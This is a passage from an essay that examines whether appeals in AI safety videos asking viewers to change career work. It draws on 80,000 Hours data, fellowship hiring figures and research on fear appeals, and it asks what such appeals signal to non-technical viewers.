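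The interviewees expected good judgement to become more valuable, including the ability to choose promising research questions and check work done by AI. Most of the technical organisations also expected that within two years they would put more value on people who can invent new lines of research. Demand is already growing for people who manage projects across organisations or turn research into policy. Some of those jobs depend more on working with people than on programming, which is moderately good news for a general audience, although they are rarely open to beginners.

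The need for juniors has not disappeared yet. When Teichman asked technical organisations about their current needs, they still strongly preferred people who could run experiments quickly on an established research programme. MATS has since added places, but more training places don't prove there are more jobs. The best evidence would be hiring figures by level of experience over several years, and Żurek could not find even good forecasts of how hiring needs will change.

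The change could come sooner or later than the interviewees expected. They spoke in late 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, which makes the early end of their range more plausible. On the other hand, Teichman said in reply to a reader that MATS had not formally checked how well the predictions in its similar 2024 report had held up. His impression was that the broad categories of researcher had lasted but that employers wanted a different balance between them.

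Supervision could matter as much as the work itself. If AI systems can run experiments but still need an experienced person to direct and check them, supervising them could take up some of the limited time senior researchers have for junior ones. A senior researcher might reasonably choose to supervise several AI agents instead of one graduate. If enough did this, the field would train fewer of the people it will need to replace its senior researchers. This is a guess, and nobody has measured it.

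The delay between a video and a job application matters for communicators. A student who sees an appeal today and spends two or three years learning to run machine-learning experiments would start applying around 2029, well within the period when employers expect to need fewer people for that work. Someone with ten years of relevant experience faces much less of this risk.

### Whether more applicants would help

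A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that the field has all the good people it needs. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, LawrenceC argues that it is hard to predict who will become a good researcher, and that people who do badly in one role may do well in a seemingly similar one. LawrenceC concludes that people should take rejection less seriously and try more things. LawrenceC also compared a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior researchers. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by a point or more on a ten-point scale. One of the two people who did best was first rated "below average".

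MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* also supports this. The information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test were a fair guide to who got in, since a successful applicant outscored an unsuccessful one 70 to 78% of the time, but they had almost no relation to how well fellows then did.

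This doesn't mean selection is random, because only people who got into MATS received ratings from mentors, and differences that mattered in selecting a group look less important within it. Height strongly affects who gets onto a professional basketball team, even though it's a poor guide to who the best player on it is. At MATS, research groups almost never ranked applicants who scored near the bottom at the third stage. The scores seem good enough to rule some people out, but not to choose precisely among the best.

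About a quarter of the applicants to MATS for summer 2026 had applied before. *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 15.2% of returning applicants made a research group's ranking, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Some had probably improved or learned how to write a better application. But people who came close the first time are also more likely to try again, so the difference doesn't mean that reapplying more than doubles a person's chances.

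However, if fellowships turn away many good people, they already have more good applicants than places. Suppose a video brings MATS another 100 applicants who are just like the present ones. At a 5.7% acceptance rate, about six would get offers, but if the number of places is fixed, six other people would miss out. The field would gain only if the new six were better than the six they replaced. The noisier the selection, the more likely the two groups are to be about equally good. So if many good people are turned away, that should comfort rejected applicants, but it also weakens the case for recruiting more people like them.

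The case for more applicants is stronger where places aren't fixed or suitable people are scarce. Żurek found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, and that at least a few policy fellowships do so despite plenty of applications. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. A wider search could also find somebody exceptional. One person who helps select participants for ML4Good, which runs short courses in AI safety, thinks the best three in a class of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. MATS concluded that the quality of its fellows depends more on who applies than on how it chooses among them. But more applicants did not reliably bring fellows whom mentors rated higher. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, while the number of applicants ranged from 878 to 1,454.

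Who the new applicants are matters much more. One additional research manager could let an organisation take on several juniors it would otherwise have turned away, and a good head of operations could let it hire more researchers. Another 100 promising graduates would mostly add competition for the same jobs, unless some of them were outstanding or willing to do work that few others want. The engineer and the nurse can't tell from an acceptance rate which of these groups they belong to, and would learn more by asking a few employers which jobs they have failed to fill.

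## How many viewers and readers change career

The best figures on how often people act on an appeal to change career come from 80,000 Hours, which counts the people who use its website and services. Many of these users were already thinking about their careers, so a general audience probably acts on such an appeal less often.

### From a visit to a job

The 80,000 Hours website had 6.6 million visits in 2024. That year 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for one-to-one career advice and gave 1,317 calls. That is about one application for every 700 visits and one call for every seven applications. The share of people who applied must be higher, since some people visit many times.

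Career advice from 80,000 Hours has become much harder to get. In 2020 it received 909 applications and held 284 calls, almost one for every three applications. By 2024 applications had grown tenfold but calls less than fivefold, because 80,000 Hours had too few advisers and had raised its standard for accepting applicants. People who get a call find it useful, rating it 6.03 out of 7 on average. But in 2024 there were about 8,000 more applications than calls. The applicants who didn't get a call had taken the appeal seriously enough to fill in a form about their careers, and 80,000 Hours doesn't report what they did next.

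The job board listed 5,498 vacancies in 2024, and users clicked on them 961,519 times. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found a position that way that year, or one for every 6,800 clicks. It thinks its count of placements may be up to three times too low, because people report placements late and many never report them. If the 2024 count is three times too low, the true number would be about 426, or one for every 2,300 clicks.

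A serious job seeker may click on dozens of vacancies, which makes these rates look worse than they are. If the average user clicked on 50 (an invented figure), then about 19,000 people used the board, and between 0.7% and 2.2% of them found a placement. But the 142 placements cover every cause on the board, including global health and animal welfare, and some were volunteer projects or grants, so fewer people moved into paid AI safety work. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many fewer.

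The newest figures, in the *Half-year update* from March 2026, come from an 80,000 Hours survey of 91 employers, which found about 181 more placements through the job board. These also include fellowships, contract work and scholarships, and some of the people may have started before 2025, so the number doesn't show whether 2025 was better than 2024. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. It also sent more weak candidates than in 2024, but employers still rated the service 8 out of 10, so the extra applications don't seem to have bothered them much.

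80,000 Hours also searches for candidates on behalf of employers. In the first half of 2025, it found 15 cases in which an organisation hired somebody whom it had not been considering and who had not applied by another route. Lucia De Santis, who coordinated a set of job adverts for 80,000 Hours in August 2026, says it has placed more than 40 people since 2025. This number is small, but it is much better evidence that 80,000 Hours made a difference than a count of clicks, because most of these people would probably not have got those jobs without the search.

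An older measure gives a far higher conversion rate (the share of people reached who do what the message asks). 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* (2016) counted 453 people by the end of 2015 who said that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their career plans in a way they thought would do more good. The site's yearly totals of unique visitors from 2011 to 2014 add up to about 292,000. That is one changed plan for every 645 visitors, and including visitors from 2015 would make the rate lower.

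The old rate is higher mainly because it counts people who planned to change career, whether or not they did. A student who decided to become a researcher and changed his mind a year later could still be among the 453. The early audience was also small and unusually committed, and some members received personal coaching. A communicator who used figures like these to promise a funder one career change per several hundred viewers would be badly wrong.

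### What the advertising showed

80,000 Hours spent its $4.8 million on adverts and sponsorship, and for most of that time the spending seemed effective. The newsletter grew from 279,000 subscribers to 562,500 in two years, and 80,000 Hours says the results on average met or exceeded its expectations. After the discouraging internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025, it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

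Adverts can bring in plenty of subscribers and still be a poor way to find promising users. If an advert costs $5 per new subscriber, and one subscriber in 10,000 is someone an AI safety organisation would be glad to hire, each such person costs $50,000, however many subscribers sign up. 80,000 Hours hasn't said what it paid per promising user or what price it would have accepted, so outsiders can't tell whether its adverts failed badly or only slightly.

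Newsletter growth slowed and website visits fell in 2025, which 80,000 Hours attributes mainly to its reduced marketing. Some of the 6.6 million visits in 2024 therefore came from people who would not have visited without an advert.

This is the closest thing to a test of whether reaching more people brings in more good recruits, and the result was discouraging. However, the researcher Neel Nanda pointed out in the discussion under *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* by Abramovitch and Austin (2025) that someone who sees an advert has not chosen to watch it. A person who watches a long video to the end has shown more interest, so video may be a better way to reach the same people. But 80,000 Hours gave up adverts after measuring who responded to them, and it had no such measurement for video when it switched.

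### What the videos cost and achieved

The AI in Context team expected its first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025, that video, on AI 2027, had 8.9 million views and the second, on the chatbot Grok, had 2.7 million, according to Chana Messinger's *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025). Five months later, a job advert coordinated by Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours listed more than 10 million views for the first and more than 3 million for the second.

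The videos were also cheap for their reach. Messinger estimates that the first cost about $160,000, including some 450 hours of staff time, and the second about $174,000. The first video's presenter gave Abramovitch and Austin a lower figure for it, $126,000. People watched the first video for about 1.4 million hours and the second for 419,000. Messinger estimates the cost per hour watched at 11 cents for the first and 39 cents for the second.

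The value of an hour of watching is much harder to estimate. Messinger compares it with an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people 80,000 Hours wants, and they probably pay less attention. But they are also less likely to have found 80,000 Hours without the video. She thinks reasonable estimates of a viewing hour's value range from 1/3 to 1/300 of a reading hour's.

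The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 100. People spent about 157,000 hours reading the website in 2024. If an hour of viewing is worth a third of an hour of reading, the first video was worth 467,000 reading hours, or about three years of reading at that rate. If it is worth a three-hundredth, the video was worth about 4,700 reading hours, or 11 days. The equivalent of one reading hour would cost 33 cents in the first case and $33 in the second. Messinger says that even the higher price compares well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile, though she doesn't give their costs.

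Messinger says the team has no good data on who watches the videos or whether they change what viewers do. The team wants viewers to act on what they have learned but isn't sure what to ask of them. The praise she lists comes from viewers, other video makers and people in the field, and none of it mentions anybody changing career. When a reader from the animal welfare movement asked what the team was trying to achieve and how it would know, Messinger replied in January 2026 that it had not settled on a final measure and so did not know how much impact it was having. She called this the team's biggest open question and hoped to have a clearer answer within a quarter or two.

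In early September 2026, the newest entry in 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* was still the update for the second half of 2025, which reports the second video's views but no career changes. "Causing career changes" was one of the three stated aims of the videos, but more than a year after the first one, people outside 80,000 Hours cannot tell even roughly how many it caused.

### The most career changes the first video could have caused

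A thousand is unlikely, because there are not enough jobs. McAleese's estimates imply that AI safety grew from 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or by about 233 a year. Suppose viewers of the AI 2027 video had filled all of a year's new jobs, and none of them would have entered the field without it. That would be one career change for every 38,000 views:

8,900,000 ÷ 233 ≈ 38,000

With the 10 million views reported in May 2026, the rate would be one in 43,000. The real rate must be lower, because many of those jobs went to people who were already studying AI safety or had never seen the video.

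The figure of 233 is uncertain, though, and it leaves out people who fill jobs that others have left. If a tenth of the 1,100 workers leave each year and are replaced, there are another 110 openings. The field could also be much bigger than McAleese thought. 80,000 Hours says that "only a few thousand people" work on the problem, although its count includes work on related dangers, such as the use of AI to seize power or make biological weapons. A field of 3,000 growing by 25% a year would add 750 jobs in the first year.

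Fellowships make the biggest difference, because Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. The table uses 2,250.

| What counts as a career change | Places in a year | Views per place |
|---|---|---|
| New jobs, on McAleese's estimates | 233 | 38,000 |
| The same, plus replacing a tenth of workers | 343 | 26,000 |
| New jobs in a field of 3,000 | 750 | 12,000 |
| The same, plus replacing a tenth of workers | 1,050 | 8,500 |
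| Research fellowships only | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| Fellowships and all jobs in the larger field | 3,300 | 2,700 |

The figure in the last row is too high because it counts twice anyone who finishes a fellowship and then gets a job. It would also count the engineer if he finished a fellowship and went back to his old work.

One person can also account for several views, and Austin notes in the discussion under the cost comparison that video makers can't see how many different people watched. If the average person accounted for two views, the last row would become one place for every 1,350 people, or 0.07%, so more than 99.9% of the audience would still not have changed career.

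Most viewers also never heard the appeal at the end of the video. The 1.4 million hours watched equal about 2.5 million complete viewings of the 34-minute video, so at least 70% of views must have stopped before the end, unless people skipped ahead. If those 2.5 million complete viewings had produced all 233 new workers, the rate would be one in 10,600. This rate is a fairer measure of the appeal itself, but a communicator choosing how to end a video still has to decide what to tell the viewers who won't change career.

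A year may be too short a period. Someone who saw the video in July 2025 might take a course, apply for fellowships and start work in 2027. Three years of growth on McAleese's figures would add 700 jobs, or one for every 12,700 views. The number of jobs also isn't completely fixed, because a viewer could start an organisation and hire others.

These limits on how many viewers could have changed career are little help in estimating how many did. If, as a guess, 5% of one year's new jobs went to viewers who would not otherwise have entered the field, the video would have brought in about 12 people, or one for every 740,000 views.

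Even at that low rate, the video could be excellent value. Twelve recruits for $160,000 would cost about $13,000 each. Even a single recruit would cost no more than a year's pay for many 80,000 Hours employees, since the jobs in Koehler's advert paid between $90,000 and $253,000. The low rate is therefore a poor argument against making the video, but a better one against judging it by the few who change career, since almost everyone who watches will do something else or nothing.

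### The case for finding a few exceptional people

Few people act on this appeal, and its main defence is the assumption behind 80,000 Hours' strategy that a few people do a large share of all the good. Under this assumption, if a video reaches even one of them, that person's work could justify the cost of reaching everyone else.

This argument is good if its assumptions hold, and they are not absurd. A researcher who finds a way to make AI systems reliably honest, or an official who gets a good law passed, could easily matter more than a hundred competent colleagues.

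An estimate of a video's effect has to compare what viewers did with what they would have done without it. The difference is the video's counterfactual effect. For one recruit, a simple estimate is the chance that she would not otherwise have entered the field, multiplied by how much more she achieves than the person who would have had her job.

Suppose the video brings in 12 ordinary recruits, each of whom had a 50% chance of entering the field anyway. If each adds one unit of value, the video's expected contribution through them is six units. Now suppose it also reaches one exceptional person who adds 100 units. If there was a 90% chance that she would have entered the field without it, its expected contribution through her is ten units, more than through the other 12 combined. If the chance was 99%, it is only one unit. The break-even point is 94%. So the argument holds even if exceptional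 people would very probably have entered the field anyway, but not if they were almost certain to.

How likely a viewer is to have heard about AI safety without the video depends on the person. A brilliant machine-learning student at a university with an AI safety group would probably have heard about the field within a year or two. The video might only have brought her in sooner, though that could still matter a lot if AGI is a few years away. A hospital operations director or an experienced civil servant is much less likely to have heard about it from colleagues. The case for the video is therefore strongest for people outside the field's usual recruiting grounds, many of whom are older or less technical than the graduates 80,000 Hours originally had in mind.

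De Santis gives some support for looking more widely. 80,000 Hours has more than 16,000 people in the database it uses to find candidates for employers, yet about half of those hired for the jobs it works on were never in it. 80,000 Hours therefore does not know all the good candidates. But the employers found these people anyway, which suggests that good candidates can also reach the field without 80,000 Hours.

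### Whether videos reach them

The best evidence that videos can recruit people concerns Robert Miles's videos. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety video makers they watched or liked best. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three said they work in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch and Austin estimate that his channel has about 530,000 hours of total watch time, well under half that of the AI 2027 video alone, so a smaller audience may be worth more than a huge one if it includes the right people.

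But three people are not many, and we don't know how many of the 50 already worked in the field. A survey of people who work in AI safety can find those whom a video brought in, but not viewers who did nothing. Miles also had about ten years to build his influence. Michaël Trazzi, who also makes AI safety videos, thinks people name Miles first mainly because he was the earliest. In ten years, people may say the same about AI in Context.

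Abramovitch and Austin tried to quantify the argument about exceptional people. They multiplied the minutes people spent watching each channel by scores for the audience, how well the message came across, and how much they themselves agreed with it. An average person has an audience score of 1, and they suggest that an audience of only the President of the United States might score a billion. But the scores are largely personal judgements. They gave Trazzi's YouTube channel an overall quality score of 0.2, while Trazzi gave it 2.7, which makes the same videos more than 13 times as valuable. This method can justify almost any video if one assumes that the right people are watching.

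In its 2018 annual review, 80,000 Hours listed among its problems that it was hard to know whether it had a reproducible way to bring about the career changes it rated most highly. With so few cases, it is difficult to tell whether they came from a good method or from luck.

The case for appealing to millions of people also depends on how easy it is to recognise exceptional ones. If it is easy, 80,000 Hours could approach them directly, as it does when it searches for candidates, and would have less need for a mass appeal. If it is hard, as the noisy ratings of young researchers suggest, the case for a mass appeal is stronger, but some of the benefit will be lost because employers will also struggle to identify exceptional people among the larger number of applicants.

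### What would settle it

The obvious first step is to ask people who have just joined a fellowship or started a job how they first heard about AI safety and whether a video changed their plans. This would cost little, and if the programmes asked everyone, they would also learn how many had never seen the videos. The answers would still overstate the effect of any one video. In a 2022 survey of 80,000 Hours users, 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism, another organisation in the movement, had also influenced their career plans. If each organisation counted everyone it had influenced, many people would appear in both totals. In the same survey, 61% said 80,000 Hours had influenced them most, but even they might have ended up in the same jobs without it.

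It is better to ask people who changed career what they would have done otherwise, and when. Someone who had already applied for a fellowship before watching should count for little, while someone who had never considered the field should count for much more. Employers could also estimate who they would have hired instead, and how much worse that person's work would have been. These answers are guesses, but a few dozen careful ones would be better evidence of the effect on careers than another million views.

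An experiment would provide stronger evidence still. 80,000 Hours could show one group of viewers an ending that asks them to consider a new career and another group an ending that asks for something else. The effect on jobs would be hard to measure, though. If the video brings in 12 people from 8.9 million views, each half of the audience would supply about six, and a split of eight to four could easily be chance. 80,000 Hours would have to compare a more common outcome, such as starting a course, and then follow those people long enough to see how many find work.

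A study of the appeal should also follow the people who don't change career, in case the appeal harms some of them. A few excellent recruits could make up for a great many indifferent viewers. They might not make up for millions who came away believing there was nothing they could do, and counting recruits can't show whether they would.

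## What the appeal tells people without technical skills

People draw conclusions from a request as well as from the argument that leads up to it. When the nurse watches a video about human extinction that ends by discussing careers, she may decide that the problem is for experts, or that she could help only by changing careers. She may suspect that the whole video was a recruitment advert. Or she may take the danger more seriously because people have given up good jobs over it. Floyd says none of these things, and nobody knows how many viewers think them, because the AI in Context team has no good data on its audience. The evidence comes from readers of 80,000 Hours' written advice, from employers, and from research on other subjects.

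Floyd also suggests smaller actions, so a defender of the video could say that Floyd never claimed only careers matter. Richard Ngo's *The career and the community* (2019) addresses a similar defence. Critics were accusing 80,000 Hours of misleading people, and its staff kept pointing to pages where they had said the right thing. Ngo took no position on whether they had. He argued that people also respond to "implicit recommendations", which they pick up from the social setting around the advice. He was writing about a community whose members could see which jobs their friends admired. A stranger watching on YouTube has fewer of these social cues, so she may rely more on what the speaker spends the most time asking for.

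### That the problem belongs to experts

The plot of the AI 2027 video encourages this conclusion, because a handful of researchers and committee members determine the outcome and none of them is anything like the nurse. Floyd then asks for better research and better policy, which she could easily take to mean more work for specialists.

In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd said it has been easy to feel that AI risk means "the alignment challenge", the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and that only researchers can help with it. He wants people to think of AI as a transformation of all of society, like the Industrial Revolution but ten times faster. He still puts loss of control over AI among the most important and neglected risks, but he thinks many of the others need people with different skills. Stopping a small group from using AI to seize power is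 largely a job for social scientists and people who understand geopolitics. Protecting the world from engineered pandemics mainly takes engineers and people who can build companies. Someone also has to work out what the law should do if AI systems turn out to be sentient.

This is a good reply to people who believe only programmers can help, but a weaker one to people who believe only experts can, because geopolitics and pandemic protection also require expertise.

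Psychologists have studied how people respond when a problem seems beyond them. Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the perpetuation of ignorance*, gave 58 Canadians either a simple or a complicated description of the economy. Those who read the complicated one felt more helpless, trusted the government more to manage the economy, and had less desire to learn about it. In a related study on oil supplies, people who felt they knew little became more reluctant to learn when the problem was urgent. In *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (Meijers and Rutjens, 2014), people who read that science was advancing quickly were less inclined to act in environmentally friendly ways than those who read that its progress was doubtful.

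These were mostly small studies of short-term reactions, and none was about AI. The video also differs from their materials because it gives viewers little reason to think that the experts have the problem under control. Floyd says there are not nearly enough people working on it, and in the first ending they fail. The nurse may conclude that the problem is for experts to solve and that they are failing, which would neither reassure her nor lead her to help. Separate research examines whether messages like this lower people's belief that they can help.

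### What "non-technical" means

Todd tells people like the nurse that AI safety organisations need staff for operations, communications and policy. He includes management, human resources, accounting, finding offices and hiring under operations. He says that anyone who has worked in business, or "pretty much any other field", might have the skills.

80,000 Hours, which he co-founded, describes a narrower need. *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports that two surveys found the hardest posts to fill were senior ones, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations, and senior manager of programmes or people. A top candidate might have led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of staff to 30, or from 30 to 100. Chief operating officers almost always leave payroll and taxes to other staff or outside consultants, so skill at those tasks would not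 qualify someone for the job.

Candidates for these senior posts also need to know a lot about AI safety. 80,000 Hours says that experienced professionals often apply for a job that fits their background and receive a vague rejection early on, usually because they haven't shown that they understand the organisation's priorities. It says employers care about this partly because senior staff make decisions about the whole organisation, and a team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will spend its money differently from an ordinary charity. It adds that people who share the mission tend to work better together, and that busy staff are reluctant to spend time teaching newcomers. Clearly defined jobs, such as setting up HR or IT systems, usually require less knowledge of AI safety. A hospital's IT manager might therefore get hired more easily than its operations director, even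 though employers need the director more urgently.

Todd's example in the interview is Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and wanted to remain a philosopher. She explored policy and non-profit work, joined the Behavioural Insights Team to work on evidence-based policy, and then moved into AI ethics. Eventually she led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her story supports Todd's point that people can come to love a subject that did not interest them at first. But she became a specialist over several jobs, which took much longer than a couple of months.

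Employers outside 80,000 Hours give a similar account. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline* draws on seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from senior staff at organisations that work on governance or on building the field. The respondents thought there might be no shortage of motivated juniors who wanted operations and management work, but they were short of people with judgement and contacts built up over years. A personal connection was the surest way in. Hiring managers who had spent most of their careers in AI safety or effective altruism could also struggle to judge experience in government, consulting or industry. That is discouraging for the nurse, whose experience may look unfamiliar to them.

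Several of those interviewed thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks. If they are right, employers could widen their search a great deal by hiring for experience and teaching the rest. One commenter, however, thought this teaching would take more individual mentoring than anyone was likely to provide. In *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience, in fields including law, operations and communications, called the move into AI safety the most complicated career transition they had made.

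Some non-technical jobs are open to people with little experience. *Jobs*, a 2026 list of vacancies, includes an entry-level policy post in Washington as well as a head of communications post that requires at least ten years' experience. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, a summary of what hiring managers wanted, says that "a few impressive projects" can take the place of years of work. But even junior applicants need something to show, and people can put in a lot of effort and still fail. One applicant quoted in *After one year of applying for EA jobs* spent 32 hours applying to be head of research operations at an Oxford institute, reached the last of four stages, and got no offer.

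The terms cause some of the confusion. Another commenter on the interviews objected to calling everyone who isn't technical a "generalist", since each of these jobs is its own specialism, and the interviewers agreed that the word was shorthand. "Non-technical" has the same fault, because it describes people by what they lack. The nurse takes it to mean that she doesn't need to write code, but an employer may mean someone who has also run a department for ten years and can argue about when AGI will arrive. If a communicator tells her the work isn't only for programmers and she then finds that most of it is for experienced managers, she may end up more discouraged than before.

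### That ordinary effort does not count

Floyd mostly asks viewers to change careers, and his alternatives are tiny by comparison. Commenting on a video, for example, is out of proportion to the possible end of humanity. A viewer who can't change careers may reasonably conclude that Floyd added the smaller requests to make her feel included.

Around the end of 2018, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that many of their friends usually came away from the 80,000 Hours website feeling demoralised, alienated and hopeless. The user thought the site was vague about what particular jobs required and included almost nothing about back-up plans, which most people would end up needing. Another user found it depressing that someone who earned $200,000 a year and gave away $60,000 of it seemed to count as a failure.

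Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that they deeply regretted demoralising anyone, but often heard the opposite from people whom the site had made more ambitious and who had found more satisfying work. They didn't think there was enough evidence to say that a large share of readers felt demoralised. They said they would count the person giving $60,000 as a significant success. If 80,000 Hours had been the main cause and the money went to its preferred kind of fund, they would rank the change among the 150 most valuable it had brought about.

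The testimony is anecdotal, and some of it is second-hand. The people complaining were also unusual, since many had organised their lives around doing as much good as possible and cared a lot about where they ranked. An ordinary viewer who can't get a job in AI safety may not care much. The website has also changed a great deal since 2018. But the reply about the donor shows that readers thought 80,000 Hours looked down on something its staff valued highly. The staff also admitted that when they mentioned the most competitive jobs, readers often concluded that nothing else on the list suited them either, even though it included government work that many more people could do. This could happen more easily at the end of a video than with a written list, which readers can go back to.

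One forum user thought that if the advice persuades a single person to do extremely valuable work, the benefit probably outweighs the disappointment of many others who were never going to change the world. The same user disliked that conclusion and thought a community owed its members more care. Another user doubted that the benefit was larger, because advice that seemed to show no concern for those who failed might also put off highly talented people. This objection is strong because nobody knows in advance whether they will succeed, and a sensible person with a family will ask what happens if they don't.

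People can also learn what an organisation thinks of them from how it treats them when they respond. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* describes a form on its website for people who wanted advice on becoming specialists on China. About 200 people filled it in before staff noticed a problem in 2020. Responses went to an outside contractor who had no instructions to reply to everyone, and some applicants probably believed that 80,000 Hours had rejected them for its main advice service without writing back. Staff thought this might have hurt people's morale and put some of them off effective altruism altogether. They have since replaced the form, but a public appeal creates the same risk for far more people.

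A career change usually achieves more than a spare-time effort, and a communicator can honestly say so. Todd says this too, but he also sees value in other contributions. In the interview he says that METR, which measures how capable AI systems are becoming, told him it had about 30 excellent projects and enough staff to do one or two of them in the next quarter. More money would help it hire more people. He has also noticed that many people who consider AI the most pressing problem donate to other causes, partly because they believe money can't do much about AI. If even these people underrate donations, the nurse probably does too.

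### That the speaker is recruiting

This suspicion is partly correct, since 80,000 Hours lists career changes among the aims of its videos, and the links under the AI 2027 video lead to courses and jobs. This matters mainly if viewers who notice it trust the rest of the video less.

Between about 2017 and 2019, the most engaged readers of 80,000 Hours came to believe that it cared about little except AI, and a forum post in November 2019 described it as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". When a member of staff informally polled several of these readers in early 2020, they thought that 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to other work on humanity's long-term future, two to five times as highly as its staff did. If people who followed the organisation closely could misread it this badly, so could a stranger who has watched one video. Staff were wary of correcting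 the mistake too forcefully, because an earlier clarification of their views on another subject had spread a much stronger message than they intended.

The complaint would be fairer today than in 2019, since 80,000 Hours has made AI its focus, though its openness about this should help. But the people in the poll already sympathised with the organisation and disagreed with it mainly about priorities. Someone who has never heard of 80,000 Hours may ask the more basic question of whether it exaggerates the danger to attract recruits.

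Many viewers first hear the case about AI from the people who want them to join, which may make them suspicious. A blood service's appeal for donors doesn't raise the same suspicion, because people already know that patients need blood. Viewers can't easily check the case about AI, and they may not know that the career advice is free. 80,000 Hours has also advertised some vacancies at AI companies, which could make a suspicious viewer wonder whose interests it serves.

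In a post about the services it does and doesn't offer, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was one of the most common ways for people to discover effective altruism but was "not the ideal introduction for many types of people". A film-maker or journalist with no jobs to fill might be a better introduction for them, but could offer less practical help to an engineer who would welcome being recruited.

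### That the danger must be real

A career change can also make the warning more believable. The anthropologist Henrich (2009) set out the general idea in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion*. People who learn from others risk being misled, so it makes sense for them to look for what Henrich calls credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions that a person would be unlikely to take unless he believed what he was saying. For example, someone who claims that a mushroom is safe is more convincing if he eats it.

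The best evidence from everyday life comes from a campaign in 58 Connecticut towns in which volunteers encouraged their neighbours to install solar panels. In *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*, Kraft-Todd, Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues (2018) found that volunteers who had themselves installed panels through the campaign recruited about 63% more households than those who had not. The volunteers chose whether to install, so the keener ones may simply have been better at persuading people, but the researchers' survey experiments also supported Henrich's explanation.

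Advice can be less persuasive when the person giving it doesn't follow it. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) describes how Americans responded when they read about a climate researcher who advised the public to use less energy. Participants found the researcher less credible, and were less willing to save energy themselves, if they learned that the researcher used a lot of it. The researcher was fictional and the participants only stated their intentions, so real audiences may be more forgiving.

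Leaving a job over AI fits Henrich's idea well when it is obvious what the person gives up. Kokotajlo has said he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left, although he expected to lose shares worth most of what his family owned. OpenAI later let him keep them. It is hard to believe he took that risk over a danger he had made up. A resignation is weaker evidence if the person doesn't explain it, as Sharma largely didn't when he left Anthropic.

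Joining an AI safety organisation may not look like much of a sacrifice to a nurse, because the salaries that 80,000 Hours has advertised for its own staff would look excellent to her. Some of the people who take such jobs could earn far more elsewhere, but she won't know that unless someone tells her. A speaker who wants his career change to count as evidence has to say what he gave up, and some speakers have given up very little.

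The solar volunteers also had an advantage over career changers. They asked their neighbours to do what they had done themselves, and many of the neighbours owned a roof and so could do it. An engineer who left a large company for AI safety can set an example for another engineer. The nurse may believe him completely and still be unable to follow his example, so it could increase her fear more than her willingness to act.

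People who warn about AI while working for AI companies resemble the climate researcher who wastes energy. Hubinger, the safety lead, was still working at Anthropic when he backed some of Coxon's claims. He may well be right that he can do more good there, but a viewer who doesn't know the arguments for staying could think he doesn't mean what he says. She could also infer that the danger can't be so great because thousands of well-informed people are happy to stay at these companies. That inference is weak, since they have salaries and friendships to protect, but it is no weaker than one based only on the few who left.

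Even an obvious sacrifice proves only that the person is sincere. Henrich developed his theory partly to explain how religions spread, and people have made enormous sacrifices for religions that contradict one another, so they can't all have been right. People who leave AI companies have an advantage over most believers, because they have seen unreleased systems and heard how managers talk about them. Their departures therefore deserve some weight, and more if they say what they saw.

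## Whether the appeal raises or lowers people's sense that they can help

Since the early 1950s, researchers have studied how people deal with the fear a warning causes, mostly using warnings about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. They agree that frightening messages work better when people think they can protect themselves, but disagree about whether such messages have no effect on people who think they can't, or make things worse.

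### How fear leads to action or avoidance

Most of this research starts from the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. An earlier model held that people respond to a threat by trying to control either the danger or their fear. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, Witte combined that model with later theories and brought fear back into them.

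In Witte's model, a person first judges how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems minor or unlikely, she loses interest and the process stops. If it seems serious and likely, she becomes afraid and then judges the action that the message recommends, asking whether she could do it (self-efficacy) and whether it would work (response efficacy).

If she answers yes to both questions, she tries to control the danger by doing what the message recommends. If she answers no to either, she can't do much about the danger, so she tries to feel less afraid. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defensive reactions that the psychologists Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953. People avoid thinking about the subject, become hostile to whoever raised it, or forget the message and play down the threat. A viewer of the AI 2027 video might close the tab, comment that the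 presenter is selling something, or decide that 2027 is implausible and forget the video.

Under the model, then, the same frightening scene can make someone who feels capable more likely to act and someone who feels helpless more likely to look away. Communicators can easily miss the second effect, because viewers who turn away in fear look just like viewers who got bored.

A message may also leave out whether people can act, in which case they fall back on experience and existing beliefs (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*). This matters for AI because few people have done anything about a danger from AI or know anyone who has, whereas almost everyone knows how to get vaccinated and has some idea that vaccines work.

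### The engineer, the graduate and the nurse

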